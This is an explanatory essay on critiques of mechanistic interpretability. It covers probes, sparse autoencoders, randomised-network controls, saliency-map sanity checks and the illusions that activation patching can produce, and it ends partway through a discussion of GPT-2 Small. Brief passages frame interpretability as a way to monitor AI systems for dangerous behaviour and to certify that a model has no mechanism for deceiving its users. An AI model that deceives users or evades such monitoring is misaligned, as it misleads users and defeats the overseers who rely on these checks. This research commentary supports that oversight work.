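# Critiques of mechanistic interpretability: do AI systems share human concepts, and can explanations of their internals be validated?

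## What does mechanistic interpretability claim, and what would count as checking a claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they cause its outputs. A neural network learns from examples, so no programmer writes the procedure it follows. Its makers can inspect every number inside it and still not know how it tells a zebra from a horse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, lists what understanding a network's procedure would make possible, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and predicting what a model will do in untested situations.

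Critics doubt whether researchers test their explanations in ways that could show them false. They also doubt whether networks sort the world into anything like the concepts people use. If networks don't, even a careful test may be testing the wrong description.

### The parts and the tools

A network that labels photographs receives each photograph as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set by training, and turns that sum into a single number called its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. The last layer gives every label a score, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

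Researchers often suppose that a property of the photograph, such as the presence of stripes, corresponds to a direction in that space, so that the stripier the picture, the further its point lies along that direction. They call such a property a feature. But as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, researchers also use "feature" for the direction inside the network. A researcher can find a direction and be wrong about what it stands for.

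Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method for finding the direction that corresponds to any human concept, meaning a category or property that people use and can recognise in new cases. To find a "striped" direction, the user collects some pictures of striped things (about thirty can be enough) and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The "striped" direction is at right angles to that boundary and points towards the striped side. A small classifier like this one, which predicts a property from a network's activations, is called a probe.

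Kim and colleagues then asked whether stripes matter for the label "zebra". For each zebra picture $x$ they computed

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of activations, $v$ is the striped direction and $h$ is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the zebra score. $S(x)$ is positive if a tiny push along the striped direction would raise the zebra score. Their summary measure is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it is positive. They also noticed a trap: a set of random pictures yields a direction too. So they retrained the classifier, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from one half.

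Researchers look for directions instead of reading neurons one by one because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes some interference, which is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful.

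If features do overlap like this, a probe finds only the ones somebody thought to ask for. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find the rest. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Given activations $x$, it produces a long list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up the dictionary directions whose numbers are not zero. Training minimises

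$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f(x))$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many directions at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the entries mean. People look at the images that activate an entry most and give it a name. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found one entry, out of 24,576, that responds to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, and stays quiet for Machu Picchu and the Argentine flag.

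The methods described so far mostly involve observing a model's activations, but researchers can also change them. In activation patching, they replace an activation with its value from another input and see whether the answer changes. For example, they might copy a layer's activations from a zebra photograph into a run on a horse photograph. In ablation, they delete the activation or set it to an uninformative value. In steering, they add a direction, such as "striped", to change the model's behaviour. Stevens and colleagues changed single dictionary entries, rebuilt the activations, added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and compared the outputs. Altering entries for bird markings changed which species the model predicted.

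A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit for recognising zebras might run from units that respond to edges, through the direction for stripes, to units that respond to stripes combined with a horse-like outline.

### Four claims about stripes

Suppose a researcher with a striped direction in hand writes that the network "recognises zebras by their stripes". That could mean any of the following:

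1. Stripes can be read off the activations.
2. The network uses that information when it scores zebras.
3. This particular circuit is how it uses it.
4. The explanation leaves nothing important out.

People run these together constantly, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

To show that stripes are readable, a probe has to identify striped things it was not trained on, preferably of new kinds (awnings, shirts). The claim fails if the probe does no better than chance on them. A randomised control runs the same analysis on a network whose learned values have been replaced by random ones. If the analysis works equally well there, the original result reveals nothing about what the network learned in training.

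A researcher can also correctly find a feature inside a model but give it the wrong name. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a hypothetical example from English-to-Spanish translation. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, and that some neuron makes the output masculine. That neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", the model may only be expressing a gender that the sentence already gives. More data of the same kind can't show which label is right. That takes sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. The striped direction has the same problem if the striped pictures all happened to be high in contrast.

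A probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores, so its success doesn't show that the network uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore use probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. One such method is to intervene on the network. If it uses the striped direction to recognize zebras, deleting that direction should lower the zebra score but leave the fire engine score unchanged. If the zebra score doesn't move, that weakens the claim but may not refute it, since the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

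Stevens and colleagues object that the method of Kim and colleagues shows only correlation. That seems a little harsh, since $S(x)$ measures how the output responds to a push. But the push is infinitesimal, and $S(x)$ does not show how much the network relied on stripes in the photograph it was given. Steering has a related limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, observe that a direction that reliably changes behaviour is a control handle, which can work by mixing several concepts or by using a route the network does not normally take.

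The philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets a stricter standard, paraphrased in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). For activations to represent stripes, they must carry information about stripes, and the network must use that information. They must also be able to misrepresent, so copying the stripe information into a run on a plain brown horse should predictably make the network more likely to treat the horse as striped.

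The circuit claim asks for more again. Patching shows that changing some set of parts changes the behaviour. It does not show that this set is the only one that would do so, or that the network needs it. What is missing is identifiability, the property that the evidence fits only one explanation in the class considered. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, spell out what a researcher quietly assumes in going from a patching result to a circuit:

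- the chosen parts account for all the causal routes to the behaviour;
- patching does not wake up some parallel route that normally lies dormant;
- the measured score reflects the behaviour of interest.

Matching outputs is weak evidence that an explanation describes how a network works, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. One demanding check is to build the proposed mechanism by hand. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Cammarata and colleagues replaced the curve-detecting parts of an image network with simple handmade ones. A claim that certain parts form a circuit fails if altering them one at a time does not have the predicted effects, and a claim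 that they are the only such circuit also fails if a different set of parts performs equally well.

Some would say that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the field as looking for one true explanatory algorithm, and notes a push towards judging explanations by their usefulness instead. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms have several levels, none of them privileged, much as a biologist may study organs or molecules. That is a fair argument for accepting explanations at different levels, but if two circuits at the same level predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong.

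To support a claim that an explanation is complete, one would run the explanation in place of the network on many inputs and lose almost nothing. A single important input on which the two differ counts against the claim, as does any part of the network that the explanation omits but whose removal changes the behaviour. Current explanations often fall well short. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite work by Miller and colleagues in which circuits approximated a network well on average but poorly on individual inputs. These gaps hardly matter for many purposes, but certifying that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users requires a complete explanation. Evidence that some feature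 is readable, or even that the model uses it, is far from enough.

### The demand for falsifiable hypotheses

The complaint that interpretability researchers do not expose their explanations to refutation is older than most of the tools above. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made it central to a general critique of the field's methods in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They acknowledge that others had already asked for more rigour. Earlier papers by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim had done so, though they dealt more with what interpretability means and what it is for.

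Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field relies on unverified intuition, and that pictures make this worse because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it is accurate. One of their case studies concerns single neurons. In a well-known example, Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Donnelly and Roegiest later deleted it, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so it barely needed the neuron even though sentiment could be read from it. Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. The networks still performed well with less selectivity, and sometimes performed better.

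They propose writing down hypotheses that could fail, and show how by improving a bad one in stages. The first version is "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network). This can't be refuted because it's unclear what "foundation" rules out. The next version predicts that selective neurons exist, which is testable but would explain little if true. A better one predicts that deleting them lowers accuracy. The strong version predicts that deleting neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a competing prediction that, if the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, deleting those directions should lower accuracy more.

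This is a good template, and the rival hypothesis is its best part. But although Leavitt and Morcos say the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, both of its experiments are deletions, and they note earlier in the paper that deleting single neurons cannot establish sufficiency.

Lee and colleagues (May 2026) judge the hypotheses from causal and mechanistic work to be weakly to moderately falsifiable, an improvement on heatmaps. They see three recurring faults. Changing a feature often shifts several behaviours at once, the same change works on one input and fails on a similar one, and several distinct features can each seem to drive the same behaviour. They cite a "refusal" feature, found in chat-formatted text, that did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

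They also rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three criteria. Probing comes closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility. The ratings are judgements supported by examples rather than a scoring rule. They do not rate circuits separately.

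Two other groups tried counting. Lin and Liu examined ten hand-picked papers and found none with a test that could falsify the assumptions behind its causal claims, though three had a partial check. Only two of the ten clearly distinguished a good validation score from proof of a mechanism, and both were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu then extended the audit to thirty papers and again found no section setting out such assumptions, but the coders for that round saw only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would rarely appear. The ten papers are therefore better evidence, although the sample is small.

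Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what the methods behind them can establish, using language models as annotators with some human checking. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supports, for example when a paper describes a successful probe by saying that a model "encodes" something. The figure drops to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overstatement. They rightly warn against concluding that the findings are untrustworthy, because an overstated result can still be sound. But a reader cannot tell from the wording which of the four claims a paper has supported.

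### The assumption that people could understand the answer

All of this assumes that there is an explanation a person could understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi make that assumption explicit. Some of the concepts a network uses will be ones that people already have, and others will be new to people but learnable. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) with a Fourier transform. This strategy was unfamiliar, and researchers understood it only in retrospect, but people could learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that matter to the network's computation and that people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation.

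Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is, roughly, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. In the strong form, people can understand everything important to such a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In the weak form, people can understand most of it. They present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue for either form, but they hold that if even the weak form is false, researchers in the field should consider working on something else.

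Both of the critics' doubts bear on this principle. If networks divide the world into categories that people cannot understand, the principle is false, or at least false of those networks. And if researchers accept explanations without serious tests, their apparent successes are poor evidence for the principle, because people can find a plausible meaning in almost anything. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can often find a convincing story in the inputs that most activate an arbitrarily chosen direction.

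The principle is still too vague to refute. It applies to systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define, and it gives no measure of "most". It ranks near the bottom of the scale that Leavitt and Morcos proposed, beside the claim about foundations. A refutable version would name a network and a task, and specify how much of the network's behaviour, including its behaviour under intervention, an explanation in human terms has to predict.

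## Can the methods find meaning in a network that has learned nothing?

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon to show why brain-imaging studies should correct for the number of statistical tests they run. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. The usual analysis of a brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes (voxels) and tests each one separately for a change in signal while the photographs are showing. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, where chance alone should produce about eight, and several of the 16 formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds.

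In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues also counted how often researchers skipped this correction. In 2008, 67 of 260 brain-scan studies in the journal *NeuroImage* lacked it, and 33 of the 42 researchers at one conference poster session did not use it.

The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. Suppose a researcher takes a language network with random weights, picks 50 directions in each of its 12 layers, and tests whether the activation along each direction correlates with the tone of film reviews. With 600 tests and a threshold of 0.05, about 600 × 0.05 = 30 directions will appear to correlate with tone by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 600, or about 0.00008. This reduces the expected number of false positives from 30 to 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a real version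 of this exercise, using 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomised copy of BERT, a language network from Google. The uncorrected analysis also found "significant" directions.

Correction removes only patterns that arise by chance. A random network can also contain real patterns that hold up on new data but come from the input rather than from learning. A researcher needs another network for comparison to identify them.

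### The randomised control

Say a probe predicts the tone of a review from a trained network's activations with 80% accuracy. The control, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formalises it, goes like this:

1. Record the score, here 80%.
2. Make $B$ copies of the network that keep its architecture (the same layers and connections) but have random weights.
3. Run the whole method again on each copy, which includes training a fresh probe.
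4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If there are $k$ of them, compute

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 copies does as well, $p$ is 1/21, just under 0.05. With 100 copies it can go down to about 0.01.

If a trained network scores clearly higher than its random copies, that shows only that training contributed something to the score. The network may still not use the property, or the researcher may have misnamed it. If the copies score just as well, the score is not evidence that the network learned anything, although it may have.

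Researchers can also randomise only part of the network or its training data. Randomising the later layers of a trained language network, while keeping the vectors it assigns to individual words, tests what those layers add. Shuffling the labels in the training data tests whether the result depends on the true link between inputs and labels. Because these controls test different things, researchers have to report what they randomised.

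### Heatmaps that outlive the network

An early use of the control was to test saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most to an image network's answer. These maps are related to mechanistic interpretability, but they explain a network's response to its input and reveal little about its parts. The simplest kind is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called Guided BackProp sets negative values to zero as the calculation works back through the layers, which makes the maps crisper.

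In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took Inception v3, a network trained to label photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, recomputing the heatmaps at each stage. The gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from a late layer. Maps from Guided BackProp and from Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods, barely changed even when all the weights were random.

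They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, produced maps that looked much the same after several stages of randomisation, with the outline of a bird still visible. A person glancing at them would have missed that the signs had scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the label now often counted against it. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs when comparing the maps, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

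This happens because these methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, or do something close to it. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their products are zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit shows up in the map of any network. In a one-layer network with a random filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so the map also traces edges. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network or training, gives very similar pictures.

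Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images confound the test. If a picture contains one centred object, a good map of the trained network should highlight that object, and a good map of a random network may well highlight it too, so the two maps can look alike and both be right. They therefore built tasks with a known correct map. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name the one from a particular group of objects. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon for the trained network, but highlighted both for the random network.

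That is a good reply, although it rests on example pictures rather than measured similarity. It shows that a method can fail on one set of images and pass on another, so one failure doesn't mean the method fails everywhere. But someone looking at a Guided BackProp map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether it reflects the network or just the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map independent of the network is useless for explaining it. They worry that the test is too weak, since both methods they tried pass it once the task is right.

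Whether a method passes also depends on how similarity is measured. One of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used compares the visual structure of two images. By that measure, GradCAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### Probes on random networks

Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Conneau and colleagues (2018) and Hewitt and Manning (2019), whose probes recovered linguistic properties with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences. The paper also reports three new experiments, each with 100 randomised copies.

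In the first, probes predicted the tone of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using the average activations at each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random copies. The gap widened in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

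A probe can classify reviews as positive or negative from a random network's activations, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The random weights still give "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, and traces of both remain after the random layers. The probe learns from its own labelled examples which traces go with praise.

The second experiment used probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and the control measures only what the trained layers add.

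In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the spread among random copies. So the model does learn something about geography beyond its word vectors. But most of the information a probe finds at a late layer was already in the word vectors, so the probe's score alone would overstate what the layers add.

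### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. (A transformer is the standard architecture for language models.) For each size they compared five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
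- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place;
- the trained model with noise for input, drawn afresh every time a word appeared.

The last of these is the floor. A word has no consistent vector there, so nothing meaningful should be findable.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder and scored them using automatic interpretability, a procedure that replaces human judges with a language model. The model reads passages that strongly activate an entry and writes a description of what they have in common. It then reads passages with certain words marked and uses only the description to predict which markings show where the entry was active. A good score is meant to show that the entry has a clear meaning.

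In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at many layers, while the noise version stayed near chance. The autoencoders also often reconstructed activations from the trained and randomised versions similarly well. The scores were insensitive to the autoencoder's quality. One with a far smaller dictionary reconstructed activations clearly worse but got about the same score.

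One entry, from a model that had received no training, responds to the word "trainers". Its description begins with people who train others, but its top passages are about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, so the entry is detecting a string of letters. A language model can describe such an entry and predict its behaviour very well, so the entry scores highly.

Heap and colleagues offer a short argument for why random networks preserve this kind of structure. Suppose the input $x$ is already a sum of a few features out of many, so that $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is a list of numbers, mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiply by any weight matrix $W$:

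$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

The result is again a sum of a few features. Only the directions have changed, and the list $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder can often find the same features as before. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In experiments, random two-layer networks with such steps made even unstructured noise easier to rebuild from a few directions. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from the language and how much from the random network.

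On this view, the autoencoder correctly captures what a random network does, which is pass words along. The mistake is to treat a high average score as a sign of learned computation.

The features themselves may still differ. As a crude test, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if entries there respond to more abstract properties, but not in the randomised models. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many different words and also had descriptions that predicted their activation well. The trained network therefore seems to contain something the random one lacks, which the standard score hides by averaging. Spread is only a stand-in for abstractness, though, since an entry that fires on unrelated words would also have a wide spread.

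The effect isn't universal. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, and they note that Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. They also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. But the gap in scores narrowed in the larger models, which is a problem for the score because those are the models people most want to understand.

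### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a trained language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In one version, they fixed the encoder, which decides how active each entry is, at random values. In a second, they did the same to the decoder, which holds the dictionary's directions. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The rest of each autoencoder trained as usual.

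They compared these versions with a fully trained autoencoder on four measures. The first is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, and the second is automatic interpretability. The third, sparse probing, picks the single entry that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and tests how well a classifier does with that entry alone. The fourth, causal editing, swaps values between entries to make the model place Paris in Japan, and tests whether it still gives French as the language people in Paris speak.

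On interpretability, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best of the partly random ones 0.87. The results on the other measures, for one common type of autoencoder, were as follows:

| Version | Variation reproduced | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
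| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across the models and layers they tested, full training gave a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Fully trained autoencoders also did better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction.

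But the advantages are often small. Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing, so a dictionary of fixed random directions achieved nearly nine tenths of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing. A dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, so one of them is likely to line up with almost any concept. This resembles the salmon case, except that the activations come from a trained model and do contain information about the concept. The chosen entry may therefore keep predicting the concept in new text, even though it isn't a unit that training discovered.

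The causal-editing result is harder to interpret, because the baseline that matched full training had a decoder with plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with some meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, which is better evidence for their case, though it still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a meaningful direction. When the decoder was completely fixed, the score fell to 0.55.

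They repeated the test on a later layer of Gemma and on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and every version scored between about 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. These results are therefore weak evidence about any of the dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built these 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries and the right number active at a time. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of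 them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a point well with the wrong features because, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations of about 20 directions add up to nearly the same point. Its reconstruction score depends on how close the sum is to the target, whichever combination it uses.

The gap was wider when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while one of the three weaker types recovered only 3. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features. On real activations, however, TopK showed no such advantage over its own partly random versions, and nobody knows whether real networks are this crowded. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones, although a separate benchmark with correlated features gave the same ranking,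 with TopK ahead.

Reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores can both be high when a dictionary has missed most of the true features or when the network has learned nothing, so neither measure is enough to validate a dictionary. Whether dictionaries help with practical tasks is a separate question. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are evaluated, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder also train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each measure.

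### When the meaning changes with the dataset

A feature can pass every randomised control and still be mislabelled. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. When they looked at the sentences that activated an individual neuron most, it seemed to encode a clear concept, but sentences from a different dataset suggested a different concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among the field's warning cases.

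Even in a trained network, the top few sentences show only one end of a neuron's range, and only as much of it as the dataset happens to contain. A polysemantic neuron's strongest examples might all concern defeats in a collection of sports reports, and burning in a collection of recipes. A researcher with only one of the collections would confidently give the neuron the wrong name. The remedy is to test the name on text from other sources, including sentences that activate the neuron only moderately.

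### Four ways to go wrong, and what to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four kinds:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests. The salmon belongs here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction and the network stores the property in some other form.
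- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the artificial data, autoencoders that reproduced the same share of the variation had found very different sets of features.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher shows with a probe that tone is readable, and reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical care addresses the first problem, and randomised controls address much of the last. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four because better estimates don't resolve it.

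It therefore proposes that researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should also report how much error remains in the best explanation. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them rather than pick a favourite. They should show how the result varies across seeds and datasets, compare it with a suitable randomised control, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal.

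Some researchers would answer that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper responds that many of the proposed improvements, such as limits on how complex a probe may be, are already statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. That seems right, and the paper's rules are hard to object to in principle. The paper adds that following them need not take much computation, since 20 random copies are enough and some controls take only a single run of the network. This is true for probes but optimistic for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so training one for each of 20 random copies would take ten days on that processor, for one layer of a model that is small by current standards.

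The rules do not apply to exploratory work, in which researchers look for hypotheses and don't yet test them. They may browse a dictionary and name whatever looks interesting, as long as they publish the names as guesses.

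## Does changing the network's internals prove an explanation right?

A probe can find stripe information in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, and comparing the result with random networks does not solve this problem. Intervention seems to solve it. If a researcher changes only the stripe information and the zebra score changes, the score depended on that information. Medical researchers run trials for the same reason, instead of only comparing people who happen to take a drug with people who don't.

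Researchers intervene on a network to test whether a part of it is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Ablation tests necessity by removing the part, and patching tests sufficiency by copying the part's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it. Causal abstraction is a more ambitious standard that compares the network with a whole algorithm. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. Interchange accuracy is the share of these changes for which the outputs match.

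Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with landmarks:

1. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome".
3. During this second run, replace the part's activation with the stored one and let the rest of the model carry on.

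If the model now answers "Paris", the part seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. But a whole part may hold a great many features, so researchers often swap only what lies along one direction. If $s$ is the activation from the source run, $t$ the activation in the target run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$t' = t + (s \cdot v - t \cdot v)\,v$$

This sets the target's component along $v$ equal to the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Researchers can look for a promising $v$ with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the output as their hypothesis predicts.

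### A patch that opens a new route

Suppose a part of a network has two activations, $a$ and $b$. Activation $a$ is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses it. Activation $b$ would change the output if it were active, but it stays at 0 on every real input. The source is then (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0).

Patching $a$ alone turns the target into (1, 0), and the output stays the same because nothing reads $a$. Patching $b$ alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching the whole part also gives (1, 0), so the output again stays the same. So far the results are correct, since the network doesn't use this part.

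Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's position along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the target's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

This switches on $b$, which changes the output. The patch has converted a difference in $a$, which does not affect the output, into a difference in $b$, which does. No real input produces (0, 1). The patch has opened a route that the network was not using, but a researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the concept.

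Makelov and colleagues found this happening in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a well-studied task called indirect object identification. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop, and must then complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already proposed a circuit for this task, made of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. Wang and colleagues had found that the ordinary neurons in layer 8, which sit between these two groups of heads, contribute little.

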